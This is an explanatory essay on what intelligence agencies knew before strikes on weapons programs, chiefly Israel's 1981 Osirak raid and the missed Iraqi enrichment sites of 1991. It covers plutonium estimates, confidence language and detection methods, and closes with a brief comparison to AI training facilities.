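# Intelligence lessons from strikes on weapons programs, from Osirak in 1981 to Iran in 2025, and their bearing on AI facilities

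## What must intelligence establish before a strike on a weapons program?

Since 1981, governments have several times bombed sites they believed belonged to nuclear or chemical weapons programs. Before each strike they relied on targeting intelligence, the information used to decide whether, where and when to attack. In August 1998 the United States fired cruise missiles at the Al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum, Sudan, largely because of a soil sample, but the evidence against the factory did not withstand scrutiny. Israel correctly identified a building at al-Kibar, in the Syrian desert, as a nuclear reactor before its aircraft destroyed it in September 2007.

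Even at al-Kibar, though, the intelligence was only a partial success, because recognizing a reactor does not establish what a government wants it for or what else that government has built.

### Six things to know

A government weighing a strike may need to know:

1. Where the site is.
2. What it does. Much of the equipment is dual-use, meaning suited to both civilian and military purposes. Wood, Glaser and Kemp (2008), in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*, pointed out that a plant built to fuel one commercial power reactor could also make enough uranium for dozens of weapons a year.
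3. What its owner intends. The plant may be just what the owner says it is, until the owner has a change of mind.
4. How soon it will matter. Ten years leaves room for diplomacy and ten weeks may not.
5. What other sites exist.
6. What the strike achieved. A damage assessment is an estimate of what a strike destroyed and how long recovery will take, and a collapsed roof is poor evidence about material that left the building a week earlier.

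Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. In the *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008), the officials told reporters they were certain about the reactor and thought it had been weeks or months from starting. But they had found no plant in the area for extracting plutonium from its fuel, and they had nothing to share about where the uranium would have come from.

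In *Iran* (2007), an estimate on behalf of all the US intelligence agencies, the National Intelligence Council judged that Iran would probably make bomb-grade uranium at covert sites rather than at its declared ones. If so, the covert sites mattered more than the ones inspectors already knew about.

### Reactors and centrifuges

The hardest step in building a nuclear weapon is getting the fissile material, which is either plutonium or highly enriched uranium.

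One route to bomb material is plutonium. Some of the uranium fuel in a running reactor turns into plutonium, and workers then dissolve the spent fuel in a reprocessing plant and separate the plutonium chemically. The other route is enrichment, which raises the share of uranium-235 from the 0.7 percent found in nature to about 90 percent, the level called weapons-grade. Most enrichment plants today use gas centrifuges, tall cylinders that spin a uranium gas so fast that the slightly heavier atoms drift toward the wall. One machine separates very little, so engineers connect many in a cascade. Wood and colleagues estimate that even early centrifuges need only 30 to 40 stages to reach weapons-grade.

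A reactor is usually much easier to find than a centrifuge plant, because it gives off much more heat. The National Academies' *Clandestine Stocks and Production of Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* gives figures for a program that produces ten "significant quantities" a year. (A significant quantity is the amount that the International Atomic Energy Agency, or IAEA, the UN-linked body that inspects civilian nuclear programs, considers enough for a first bomb: 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 of highly enriched uranium.) The reactor would give off about 250 megawatts of heat, as much as a small city, which infrared sensors on satellites can detect. The equivalent centrifuge plant would hold about 10,000 machines on 10,000 square meters of floor and draw some 300 kilowatts, like many large commercial buildings. Wood and colleagues assumed a higher power density, which would bring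 a plant of that size to 1.6 megawatts. Either figure is less than one percent of the reactor's heat. A centrifuge plant also leaks very little gas, because most of its pipes run below atmospheric pressure and air leaks in instead.

A government that wants to strike a reactor before it starts has to recognize it without its most conspicuous signal, a vapor plume. Zhang and von Hippel (2000), in *Using commercial imaging satellites to detect the operation of plutonium-production reactors*, showed that analysts could spot plumes from large cooling towers in commercial images, but only a running reactor produces one. The Syrian reactor never ran, and Syria brought it to the point of completion under a false roof and behind thin outer walls, even though the National Academies had judged it practically impossible to disguise plutonium production.

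Centrifuges also shorten the timetable, because operators can feed a plant's low-enriched product back into the same machines and begin making weapons-grade uranium within days. Kemp's *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* argues that if countries can build such plants by themselves and in secret, controlling technology will not suffice, and institutions may have to go back to working on why states want the bomb. That makes intent more important to establish, and it is the hardest of the six things to observe.

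### Where the information comes from

Satellite images are good for showing a facility's location, size, construction and changes over time. In *A Guide to Satellite Imagery Analysis for the Nuclear Age*, Krawec (2025) examined a Chinese breeder reactor site and identified the domed reactor building, a probable turbine hall, the water discharge and the security fence. Clouds, coarse resolution and out-of-date images limit what analysts can see. A plant's design can also make its status hard to judge. This reactor is cooled by liquid sodium, so an analyst who sees no steam cannot conclude that it is off. Krawec also already knew from published sources what the site was, which makes an image much easier to interpret.

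Taking more pictures of a site can even mislead analysts. After the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a US government panel, the WMD Commission, examined why intelligence agencies had reported weapons that did not exist. According to its *List of Findings and Recommendations*, analysts saw more activity at suspected Iraqi chemical sites and did not realize that the increase may have come from photographing the sites more often.

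Human sources can reveal things that cameras can't, including purpose and intent. The National Academies called them the surest way to find a hidden store of weapons, since a building the size of a house could hold hundreds. Secret programs also need staff, and a single defector may be enough to expose one. South Africa's program reportedly employed about 1,000 people over its lifetime, though never more than 300 at once. But sources can also lie or repeat hearsay. US judgments on Iraqi biological weapons before 2003 depended almost entirely on one informant, who was making up his claims.

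Intercepted messages and stolen files can show who is buying what from whom. The agencies' best work on Libya came from getting inside the black-market network of A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani metallurgist who sold centrifuge parts and blueprints. They learned accurately what Libya had acquired but were worse at judging how well Libya could use it. The *List of Findings and Recommendations* criticizes analysts for sometimes treating a purchase as a capability. In Iraq the intercepts helped little, because most of the goods had both civilian and military uses.

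Physical samples can provide very specific evidence. Isotopes in dust that an inspector wipes from a wall can reveal whether anyone enriched uranium there and to what level, but the inspector needs access to the site. Other evidence can be collected from a distance. An IAEA group estimated in 1999 that air samplers could detect krypton-85, a gas that reprocessing releases, more than 100 kilometers downwind of a small plant. However, *Environmental Detection of Clandestine Nuclear Weapon Programs* (Kemp, 2016) found that nobody had deployed a robust system of this kind, partly because simple countermeasures exist. Outsiders also need to know how officials collected and tested a sample before they can judge the result. *Analytical credibility* (Rouhi, 1999) reported that they could not do this for Al-Shifa because the US government released no details to support its finding.

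Inspections combine several of these methods with legal access. The IAEA's safeguards are the inspections, seals, cameras and accounts it uses to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. They are meant to detect a diversion early enough for governments to respond, and to deter diversion through the risk of being caught, but they cannot physically stop it. Inspectors highly value continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of where the material is and how much there is, because the record is hard to reconstruct later even if the host government cooperates. South Africa gave up its six bombs, opened its records and let inspectors interview its staff, but the IAEA could still account for its highly enriched uranium only to within about 5 percent, or just under 25 kilograms, which is roughly enough for one more bomb.

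Different kinds of source are not necessarily independent checks on each other. In its chapter on *Collection*, the WMD Commission described a near-complete failure across every type of source on Iraq. It also found that the people gathering information had absorbed the analysts' consensus and tended to ignore evidence that contradicted it.

### Confidence is not probability

US intelligence agencies rate how likely a judgment is to be true separately from their confidence in it, which is how well the sources and reasoning support it. Readers often confuse the two. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive that binds all US intelligence agencies, defines seven bands of probability, including "likely" (55 to 80 percent) and "very likely" (80 to 95 percent). High confidence doesn't require high probability. For example, someone can be highly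 confident that a fair coin has an even chance of landing heads.

The National Intelligence Council defined three confidence levels in its 2007 Iran estimate. High confidence generally means that the information is good or that the question allows a solid answer. The council added that such a judgment can still be wrong. Moderate confidence means that the information is credible and plausible, but not good enough or corroborated enough for high confidence. Low confidence means that the information is questionable or fragmentary, or that there are serious concerns about the sources.

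The directive bars analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, which the 2007 estimate had done repeatedly. Separating them has not cleared up the confusion. The National Intelligence University (2024), the agencies' own college, criticized the 2007 version of the standards for requiring confidence levels without defining them, and the 2015 text does not define the three levels either. All the agencies base confidence first on the quality of the sources, but some also consider the assumptions or the chance of deception, so "moderate" may mean different things at different agencies.

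The university's paper gives a made-up example of a nonsensical pairing: Sylvania will almost certainly invade Freedonia tomorrow, and we have low confidence in this. The al-Kibar briefing came fairly close to it. Officials said they believed the reactor was for weapons and could see no other reason for it, but they rated their confidence in that judgment low. This is more defensible than it sounds, because they had ruled out electricity and thought research unlikely, but had no direct evidence of a weapons program. Ruling out the alternatives can make a conclusion probable even when there is little direct evidence for it. But the caveat is easily lost when the judgment is passed on. In its *Statement by the Press Secretary* (2008), issued the same day, the White House told the public that there was "good reason to believe" the reactor was not for peaceful purposes, with no confidence rating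 in the opening lines.

Intelligence agencies can revise even judgments they make with high confidence. In 2005 the US agencies judged with high confidence that Iran was determined to develop nuclear weapons. In 2007 they judged, also with high confidence, that Iran had halted its weapons program in 2003.

Uncertainty also grows when one judgment rests on another. The WMD Commission used the term "layering" for the way analysts built broad conclusions on narrower ones without carrying forward the uncertainty at each step. If the case for a strike depends on four independent claims, each 80 percent likely to be true, the chance that all four are true is about 41 percent.

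### Two ways to be wrong

A false positive is a judgment that a weapons activity exists when it does not, as in Iraq in 2003. A false negative is a failure to detect one that does exist. Partial misses are also common. For example, US agencies learned only after the war in Afghanistan that al-Qaeda's biological weapons work was further along than they had thought.

With the same evidence, reducing one error usually means accepting more of the other. In an example from the National Academies, a state has 100 tons of nuclear material, and inspectors can estimate the total to within 2 tons at 95 percent confidence. They raise the alarm if the declared amount falls below their range. A state that hides 0.4 tons escapes detection 94 percent of the time, and if the material is plutonium, 0.4 tons is 50 significant quantities. An honest state would set off the alarm about one time in forty. Inspectors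 can tighten the threshold to catch more cheats, but they will also accuse more honest states unless their measurements improve, which is the only way to reduce both errors.

Judgments about intent can't be calculated this way, so the burden of proof serves as the threshold. Before 2003, analysts in effect demanded proof that Iraq had no weapons, a standard that makes false positives likely. But the Carnegie Endowment (2007), a Washington think tank, noted in its reading of the Iran estimate that information about work on the weapon itself can confirm a program but is exceedingly difficult to get, so the lack of such information is only weak evidence that no program exists.

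### Why AI comes into it

An AI model is made in a training run, a long computation on many specialized chips. The chips sit in data centers, large buildings full of computers, with enough power and cooling to run them. The training run produces the model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, which are stored as files.

People compare AI projects with nuclear ones because they expect the most capable systems to shift the balance of power between states, or to be dangerous on a similar scale, and because both kinds of project depend on scarce equipment at large sites that use a lot of electricity. Some have even proposed that states sabotage a rival's AI project. A government would need to know largely the same six things about an AI project, but the answers may differ. A state can move enriched uranium but cannot copy it, whereas if it had copied a model's weights to another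 building, it would still have them after losing the first.

### A thin and partial record

There are about half a dozen cases to learn from, all chosen by governments that thought they knew enough to strike. The public record omits most of the sites they considered but left alone and all of the sites they never found, so nobody can calculate an error rate by counting hits and misses.

Much of the documentary record is also secret, or comes from people with a strike to defend. In April 2000 President Clinton asked whether the CIA had picked the wrong target in Sudan. *Response to the President Concerning the Al-Shifa Target* (Clarke and McCarthy, 2000) included a draft reply that defended the attack but conceded that the case rested on "incomplete, but persuasive" information. The Clinton Library's copy lacks its second page. At the 2008 briefing on Syria, officials refused to discuss their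 sources. The WMD Commission reached eleven findings about intelligence on Iran and North Korea, but the public list omits their content.

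## Did Israel know what the Osirak reactor could produce?

On 7 June 1981, eight Israeli F-16s bombed a French-built nuclear reactor at Tuwaitha, just outside Baghdad. The attack took less than two minutes and killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French engineer. The reactor's location and builder were well known, but people disagreed then, and still disagree, about how much plutonium it could have made, whether Saddam Hussein meant to use it for that purpose, and how long Israel could have waited.

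In late 1974, Iraq began asking France for a gas-graphite reactor, which would have made enough plutonium for five to eight warheads a year, according to Reiter (2005), *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*. France refused and instead sold Iraq Osirak, a copy of a research reactor near Paris called Osiris, along with a small companion reactor called Isis. Engineers use this kind of reactor to test how fuels and metals hold up under intense radiation, so they need to be able to put samples in and take them out. The same access lets an operator put in natural uranium to make plutonium. Italy sold Iraq several laboratories for the same site, including "hot cells", shielded rooms where technicians could separate plutonium from irradiated uranium.

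Israel followed the Osirak project closely, according to *Operation Opera*, by the former Israeli intelligence analyst Rafael Ofek in Israel Defense. A working group called New Era brought together officers from the Mossad (Israel's foreign intelligence service) and military intelligence with scientists from the atomic energy commission. By mid-1977 they had the project plan and pictures of the earthworks, which revealed the reactor's position because the builders had dug straight down there. Signals officers learned to identify the project's messages by the contractors' telex numbers, which worked better than searching for words like "nuclear". In early 1980 they intercepted a telegram about a welding machine that had gone missing inside the reactor building, and the analysts knew which room it was in. Later that year they obtained the thickness of the concrete around the spent-fuel pool.

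Ofek is describing a success of his own profession, so he may have made it sound better than it was. Even so, Israel clearly knew the building very well. The reactor's output was harder to establish, because it depended on how Iraq would use the reactor once it was running.

### One kilogram a year or eight

Reiter collected four estimates of how much plutonium the reactor could make in a year, and the highest is eight times the lowest. He estimated that the most compact and sophisticated type of bomb needs 5 kilograms of plutonium. Iraq may not have been able to build one, so the last column below uses the IAEA's figure of 8 kilograms.

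| Estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to 5 kg | Time to 8 kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIA | 1 kg | 5 years | 8 years |
| Iraq | 2 kg | 2.5 years | 4 years |
| France | 4 kg | 15 months | 2 years |
| Israel | 8 kg | 7.5 months | 1 year |
| CIA, with a uranium blanket | 10 kg | 6 months | about 10 months |

These times assume steady production and leave out the work of separating the plutonium and building a bomb. Other estimates vary even more. Shortly after the raid, the US Congressional Research Service estimated that producing enough plutonium for one warhead would most likely take 10 to 30 years, even if Iraq evaded every inspection. Jeremy Tamsett, who has defended the raid in print, assumed 25 kilograms a year, enough for a bomb about every ten weeks.

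The estimates differ so much largely because plutonium output depends on where the operator puts the extra uranium. Plutonium forms when uranium-238 absorbs a neutron, and a reactor that sits in ordinary water has few neutrons to spare. CIA analysts considered two arrangements in *The Iraqi Nuclear Program* (1983). If Iraq loaded natural uranium into the vacant positions in the core, it would get about 1 kilogram of plutonium a year, and only by running the reactor constantly at full power. If it built a "blanket", a layer of uranium around the core that catches escaping neutrons, it might get as much as 10 kilograms a year.

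The CIA's upper figure is therefore higher than Israel's, which suggests that the disagreement was not mainly about physics. The CIA analysts preferred the low figure because they strongly believed that the French or the IAEA would notice a blanket. It is hard to see how Israel could have reached 8 kilograms without assuming a blanket or something like it. (The CIA wrote its assessment two years after the raid, about a reactor that France might rebuild, so Israel did not have these numbers in 1981.)

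Estimates of the reactor's plutonium output also depend on its power and fuel supply. Its nominal power was 70 megawatts, but Reiter notes that a heavy-water attachment limited it to 40. Plutonium output rises roughly in proportion to power, so using 70 instead of 40 raises an estimate by a factor of 1.75. Making plutonium in a blanket also uses up the reactor's own fuel faster. The CIA estimated that Iraq would probably have needed six core loads of French fuel to keep a blanketed reactor at full power, instead of the usual three or four.

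The reactor's fuel could also have given Iraq a faster route to a bomb. It was uranium enriched to 93 percent, already weapons-grade, and France delivered about 12 kilograms of it in 1980, roughly half a bomb's worth by the IAEA's measure. Israel worried that Iraq would receive several loads and divert some of them. France offered to substitute "Caramel", a new fuel enriched to about 7 percent, but Iraq refused it. Israeli experts dismissed the offer as a smokescreen, since Caramel would not be ready for years and Iraq could still use the reactor to make plutonium. The CIA later agreed with them about plutonium. Reiter thinks Caramel would have made plutonium production harder, though not impossible.

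Israel may not have known that France had already secretly dealt with much of the risk from the reactor's uranium fuel. *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor may have fuelled Saddam's nuclear ambitions* (Daragahi, 2021) describes a declassified US cable about a meeting in Paris on 25 July 1980. A French official told American diplomats there that France was irradiating the fuel before shipping it, without telling the Iraqis. Irradiated fuel is dangerous to handle, and extracting the uranium requires heavy shielding. After the raid, the IAEA counted one fresh fuel assembly and 38 irradiated ones. That fits the French account, because the main reactor had never run. The National Security Archive, a Washington research group that obtained the cable, judged that the measure would have been effective but could not establish whether France had told Israel about it, according to its summary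 in Shafaq News' *Israeli Attack on Iraq's Osirak 1981* (2021).

### Who would have noticed

Reiter argues that Iraq could not have secretly made enough plutonium for a bomb, and gives three reasons. French technicians worked at the reactor continuously and filed daily reports. IAEA inspectors would have come every two to four weeks once the reactor was running, and would probably have had cameras over the pool. France also controlled the fuel, so it could see how much Iraq was using and could cut off the supply.

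Producing the plutonium would have been conspicuous. Reiter cites an estimate that producing enough for one bomb meant moving highly radioactive uranium rods in or out of the pool about 1,200 times. Each rod was a meter long and weighed up to 20 kilograms. If that number holds at every rate of production, then at Israel's estimate of 8 kilograms a year, the operators would have made more than five movements a day for seven and a half months. At the CIA's estimate of 1 kilogram a year, they would have made fewer than five a week, but for five years and through at least 60 inspections. Iraq could not easily have worked faster without becoming easier to detect, so an estimate that assumes both the highest output and no detection is probably too pessimistic.

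Roger Richter, a former IAEA official, disagreed. He told a US House subcommittee after the raid that there was no provision for cameras at the reactor. His critics replied that he offered no specific facts and had never been assigned to Iraq. Reiter adds that the IAEA and Iraq had not yet drawn up the detailed inspection plan, because the reactor was not running. Even if Richter was right that nobody had agreed on cameras, the plan might still have included them.

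Other skeptics pointed out that Iraq could produce plutonium between inspectors' visits. Samples routinely move in and out of a test reactor, so a suspicious movement is less obvious. Iraq could black out the site as a wartime precaution, as it did in January 1981, and leave the cameras useless. Inspectors might also have no right to enter the Italian hot cells. Reiter answers most of these objections by pointing to the French staff, who would have been there when the inspectors were not.

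That answer is weaker than it looks, because the French staff had already left once. On 30 September 1980, a week into the Iran-Iraq war, two Iranian jets bombed Tuwaitha, and most of the foreign technicians fled. Iraq then kept inspectors out for months, saying the site was unsafe. Reiter writes that some French technicians stayed and had access to the fuel. But on 17 December 1980, Samuel Lewis, the US ambassador to Israel, told Prime Minister Menachem Begin that the technicians still in Baghdad could not get into the site, though they believed that nobody had tampered with the uranium. Lewis repeated those talking points to Washington two days after the Israeli raid, in *Israeli Strike on Iraqi Nuclear Facility* (1981). The IAEA inspected the fuel in late June 1980 and not again until mid-January 1981. It accounted for all the fuel, so the lapse did no harm, but the Israelis had reason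 to doubt that the technicians and inspectors would always be there.

They also doubted France. Ofek recalled a conviction that France and Italy would put profit ahead of any scruples. The CIA thought in 1983 that neither country would cut off all nuclear dealings with Iraq, which sold them oil and bought their weapons. But France had refused to supply the gas-graphite reactor and was quietly altering the fuel, which suggests it was concerned about proliferation. However, its right to keep people at the site ran only until 1989.

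Iraqi scientists' later accounts mostly support Reiter. Imad Khadduri called the idea of secretly making plutonium there "delusional". Khidhir Hamza co-wrote a 1998 article reporting that the Iraqis expected to get around the inspections and cameras, but he conceded in 2003 that cheating with that reactor was difficult. Neither statement is strong evidence, because former colleagues accused Hamza of exaggerating his role. A large diversion would probably have been discovered. It is much less certain that France would then have acted quickly, and no one could have predicted that political decision from knowledge of the reactor.

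### What Saddam wanted

In September 1975, while negotiating for the reactor, Saddam publicly called the deal "the first actual step in the production of an Arab atomic weapon". *Israel's Attack on Osiraq* (Ford, 2005) quotes an Iraqi newspaper's report, after the Iranian raid, that Deputy Prime Minister Tariq Aziz had assured Iranians the reactor was for use against "the Zionist enemy" and not against them.

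Iraq's internal records are consistent with the speeches. The scholars Hal Brands and David Palkki studied Iraqi files and recordings that US forces captured in 2003. They concluded that Saddam wanted a bomb mainly to deter Israel from using its nuclear weapons, so that Arab armies could fight a long conventional war. Israel could not read those files in 1981, but they largely support its alarm about Saddam's aims.

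A few months before the raid, CIA analysts described Iraq's actual program as still rudimentary and far behind Pakistan's. Iraq was buying basic instruments abroad. Some of its purchases suggested weapons work, such as very pure calcium metal, which chemists use to turn uranium or plutonium compounds into metal. But even in 1983 the CIA saw "no identifiable nuclear weapon program". Mahdi Obeidi, another Iraqi scientist, remembered that the idea of getting bomb material from Osirak did not match the reality, and wrote that the reactor's aluminum pipes had flaws that would have cost some $25 million to repair. Khadduri claimed that the weapons program began only after the raid. Reiter thinks this goes too far, citing Hamza's account that in December 1979 Saddam ordered his scientists to build a bomb.

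The United States distinguished between Iraq wanting the option to build nuclear weapons and having decided to build them. The Wilson Center's *The Israeli Raid Against the Iraqi Reactor* (2021) reports that in July 1979 American diplomats told Italy of their "strong belief" that Iraq was pursuing a nuclear capability. According to Lewis's more guarded talking points for Begin, there was no hard evidence that Iraq intended to build weapons, but its program was bigger than it needed and was meant to give it the option.

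A week after the raid, a White House aide, Douglas Feith, drafted a memo telling President Reagan what Lewis had said to Begin. *Diplomatic Background to Israeli Raid on Iraq's Nuclear Reactor* (Feith, 1981) repeated the belief that Iraq wanted a weapons option but did not mention the lack of hard evidence.

### The deadline and the doubters

The Israeli government defended the timing of the raid by saying the reactor would soon start up. Its statement after the raid, which the United Nations circulated, gave two possible start-up dates, early July and early September 1981. Once the reactor started, its core would be "hot", and bombing it might spread radioactive material over people nearby. Lewis understood that US analysts agreed with Israel that the reactor was essentially ready, pending the delivery and installation of more fuel. He found the narrow window for a strike credible if one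 accepted Begin's premise that an Iraqi weapons capability would become an unacceptable risk within one to three years.

The start-up date set the deadline for a strike without fallout, but Iraq would have needed more time to build a bomb. If the reactor had started on 1 July 1981 and Iraq had begun diverting at once, it would have had 5 kilograms of plutonium in mid-February 1982 at Israel's estimated production rate, or in July 1986 at the CIA's. Iraq would then have had to turn the plutonium into a weapon, and Reiter lists design problems, including the explosive lenses and the neutron initiator, that Iraqi scientists had not fully solved by 1991.

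Israel's intelligence chiefs disagreed with Begin. Yehoshua Saguy, the head of military intelligence, and Yitzhak Hofi, the head of the Mossad, both opposed the strike. Saguy thought that Iraq was still years away from having the material for a bomb and that Israel should keep looking for another solution. The Jewish Virtual Library's *Operation Opera* gives the rival estimates of how soon Iraq could have a bomb as one to two years and five to ten years. These roughly match the two ends of the plutonium table, so the disagreement over timing may largely have come from the disagreement over how much plutonium the reactor could produce.

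Begin heard less and less of the opposing view. Ezer Weizman, his defense minister, had chosen an air strike in early 1980 and then suspended the plan. According to Ofek, the officer who knew the reactor best waited in another office during the meeting about the strike. He was too junior to go in without being called, and nobody called him. Weizman resigned in May 1980. Begin took over the defense ministry and restarted the preparations, and Ford concluded that his holding both posts reduced the dissent that reached the cabinet. Most ministers learned of the raid only when they arrived at Begin's house, after the planes had taken off, according to Kroeger's *Recap of Israel's Attack on Iraq's Nuclear Reactor June 7 1981*.

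Israel had reasons to wait. François Mitterrand, who had become president of France in May, was friendlier to Israel than his predecessor and keener to tighten controls on nuclear exports. But Lewis suspected that Begin also had motives for acting quickly that were unrelated to plutonium. He thought Begin wanted to send Syria a message about its missiles in Lebanon and was partly thinking of the election three weeks away.

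### The bunker

A few days after the raid, Begin claimed that the bombs had also destroyed a secret installation, hidden from inspectors deep under the reactor, where Iraq had planned to make its weapons. Time's *Attack* reported the depth as about 132 feet. The next day Begin changed it to 13.2 feet. The IAEA and the French designers denied that any such room existed at any depth, and Time's reporters thought he probably meant the guide chamber, a sealed area where physicists experiment with neutrons from the reactor.

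In *Iraqi Nuclear Program* (McFarlane, 1981), dated 13 June, Robert McFarlane, a senior State Department official, asked US intelligence agencies what evidence they had of special underground facilities at the site. He also asked whether their sources in Iraq were good enough for high confidence about what its nuclear officials were deciding. JTA's *White House Denies Security Advisors Differed over Penalty for Israel* reported that the department told reporters it could not confirm that the bunker existed. Citing a declassified National Security Council document, Daragahi reports that American officials found no evidence of a bunker, and that when they pressed Israel for its specific intelligence on weapons work at Osirak, they got vague worst-case scenarios.

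Begin was probably describing a real room but got its purpose wrong. Reiter mentions a neutron hall below the reactor, destroyed in the raid, where Iraq could have made some plutonium, though less efficiently than in the core. Israeli analysts should have known about this hall. The lowest level in Ofek's description of the building is 15 meters down, so a room at 40 meters would have been far below anything in the plans Israel had spent years collecting. The false claim seems to have arisen somewhere between the analysts and the prime minister, and it damaged the credibility of a case backed by a good deal of solid intelligence.

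### What Israel knew

Israel had a complete answer to only one of the six things to know before a strike, the reactor's location. It knew the design in detail, but its estimate of the output was at the high end and assumed that Iraq could take conspicuous steps without being stopped. Israel was right about Saddam's general aim but could not show that he had a workable plan for this reactor. It had a reasonable estimate of when the reactor would start up, but no agreed date for a bomb. Other sites were a smaller problem in 1981 than they would be later, because the known program was concentrated at Tuwaitha, where Israel was also watching the Italian laboratories.

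Israel assessed the damage quickly. Saguy told American attachés that evening that the pilots had reported the reactor totally destroyed, according to a State Department cable (1981). Film from the aircraft, which analysts watched around midnight, showed that the bombs had hit but not how much damage they had done. Confirmation came at 3 a.m., when Israel learned of a French engineer's report to his colleagues in France. He had walked into the dark building with a flashlight and found smashed concrete and water where the fuel pool had been. His account slightly overstated the damage. CIA analysts later concluded that many components below ground had survived with little or no damage, and that France could rebuild the reactor in one to three years.

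The effect on Saddam's plans was much harder to see. In August 1981 the State Department's intelligence branch judged that the raid had temporarily set back Iraq's nuclear research but might have increased its interest in a weapon. Saddam was about to expand the program and hide it.

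## Why did most of Iraq's nuclear program escape notice before the 1991 war?

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and on 17 January 1991 a coalition led by the United States began bombing Iraq, partly to destroy its nuclear program. The day before, the coalition's target list contained two nuclear sites: the research center at Tuwaitha, where Osirak had stood, and a uranium mine at Al Qaim, some 300 kilometers northwest of Baghdad. By the end of October, UN inspectors had found 21. Both counts come from the U.S. Air Force's *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993), whose civilian and military analysts could read the planners' files. The survey concluded that the bombing had no more than "inconvenienced" Iraq's plans for a bomb.

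### From a reactor to enrichment

After Israel's raid, Iraq tried to buy another reactor and could not. It then designed one in secret, but shelved the project in 1988 without building it. Enrichment suited Iraq better because it needs no reactor and Iraq could divide the work among buildings far apart, so that one air raid would not end it.

*Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons* (Albright 1997) draws on Albright's work as an inspector and on interviews with Iraqi scientists. The scientists told inspectors that they had looked at enrichment before the 1981 Osirak raid but that the leadership decided to pursue it only afterward. Saddam chose Jafar Dhia Jafar, Iraq's leading nuclear physicist, to run the program. Jafar had been imprisoned since 1979 on suspicion of helping the opposition. Reiter writes that Saddam brought him back in September 1981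 and told him to build a weapon in secret.

By Reiter's figures, which are rough, the program then grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. The New York Times' *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program* (1991) put the workforce at 10,000 or more, and the U.S. Air Force researchers put it above 20,000, presumably because they counted more than scientists. By any of these counts, the program was far bigger than South Africa's.

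Iraq hid all this partly by staying in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which it had promised not to build nuclear weapons and had accepted IAEA safeguards. Saddam considered leaving the treaty after the raid, but Jafar talked him out of it. "Better we stay inside and learn how to deceive them," Jafar said, in an account that Reiter quotes. Inspectors could keep confirming that Osirak was in ruins, and Iraq could pretend that it had given up its nuclear ambitions when the reactor was destroyed.

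The Iraqis also asked the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, how to protect their factories. According to Reiter, Soviet advisers taught them to spread out and disguise buildings and to hide heat sources from reconnaissance. The advisers also showed them how to build walls that blow outward in an explosion and leave the frame standing, so that workers can rebuild quickly.

Iraq did some of the secret work close to the inspectors, running four experimental enrichment machines in building 80 at Tuwaitha, on the same grounds as its declared reactors. The machines began enriching uranium in the spring of 1988, about two years after a smaller prototype first separated any. Safeguards inspectors were checking the nuclear material that Iraq had declared, which did not include the uranium in these machines.

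### Known buildings, unknown purposes

Before the war, the US military's catalog of installations already listed Tarmiya and Ash Sharqat, two of the nuclear program's most important sites, but intelligence agencies did not understand what they were for.

| Site | Purpose | How US planners saw it | In the air campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuwaitha | Research center with reactors and test machines | Nuclear target from the start | Heavy damage |
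| Tarmiya | Electromagnetic enrichment plant | "Suspected" nuclear site, added during the war | Bombing |
| Ash Sharqat | Twin of Tarmiya, still under construction | Missile site | Bombing, for the wrong reason |
| Al Atheer | Weapon design and explosives work | Nuclear target only in the last days | Bombing |
| Al Furat | Factory for centrifuges, nearly complete | Ordinary industrial plant | No attack |
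| Rashdiya | Centrifuge development center | Apparently unknown | No attack |

Al Atheer and Al Furat, both south of Baghdad, mattered to Iraq's nuclear program. In October 1991 a Pentagon spokesman, Pete Williams, told reporters that aircraft had attacked and "neutralized" Al Atheer but had left Al Furat alone because planners took it for a general industrial facility. The Los Angeles Times' *Iraq Nuclear Site Never Hit, U.S. Says* reported his remarks but counted both sites as survivors of the war, and added that senior Pentagon officials blamed bad weather and poor intelligence. Williams also played down Al Atheer, arguing that research gives an enemy no combat power during a war, which is a reasonable way to set priorities for a six-week campaign but a poor one if the aim is to end a weapons program.

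Sparing Al Furat probably did less harm than it seemed to at the time. Press reports in 1991 described it as already making centrifuges, but Albright found that construction was unfinished and that Iraq had never mass-produced them. The planners still misjudged what the plant was for. Iraq had hired a German and a British firm to fit out its clean rooms, and the German contract covered a building with a hall for a 100-machine cascade, so some people in Europe had a much better idea of the plant's purpose than the planners did.

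Damage assessments covered only the sites on the target list, so good results there revealed little about a program with 21 facilities. The list of nuclear targets had grown to eight by the end of the war, and the US Defense Intelligence Agency rated five of them destroyed, two damaged and one still working. Two days later, the planners received a new list of eight targets in case the bombing resumed. It included places that nobody had previously tied to nuclear work, such as Ash Sharqat.

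### Why nobody looked for electromagnets

Tarmiya and Ash Sharqat were sites for electromagnetic separation, the largest effort that outsiders missed. This method sends a beam of electrically charged uranium atoms through a strong magnetic field, which bends the path of the lighter uranium-235 slightly more than that of uranium-238. In Iraq's biggest machines, the beam followed a curve 1.2 meters in radius. After half a circle, the two kinds of uranium would have been only about 15 millimeters apart and would have landed in separate collecting pockets.

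The United States built such machines, called calutrons, during the Second World War and used them to enrich the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb. They were slow and inefficient, and The New York Times reported that American analysts had discounted the possibility that Iraq would use them. The analysts had focused on efficiency, but Iraq cared more about finding a method it could master without attracting attention. Its scientists had considered the same drawbacks in 1981 and chosen calutrons anyway. The method was well documented in open literature, largely because the United States had declassified much of it. The machines were big and had no fast-moving parts, so inexperienced engineers could build them in Iraq. No international export control list covered the main equipment.

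Iraq took further steps to keep the plants inconspicuous. Tarmiya drew its electricity from a substation half a kilometer away, through lines buried to conceal how much power the plant used. A Yugoslav firm built many of Tarmiya's buildings, but Iraqis alone built Ash Sharqat, a near copy about 200 kilometers northwest of Baghdad, so no foreign contractor could reveal it. If an enemy found and destroyed one plant, the other might survive.

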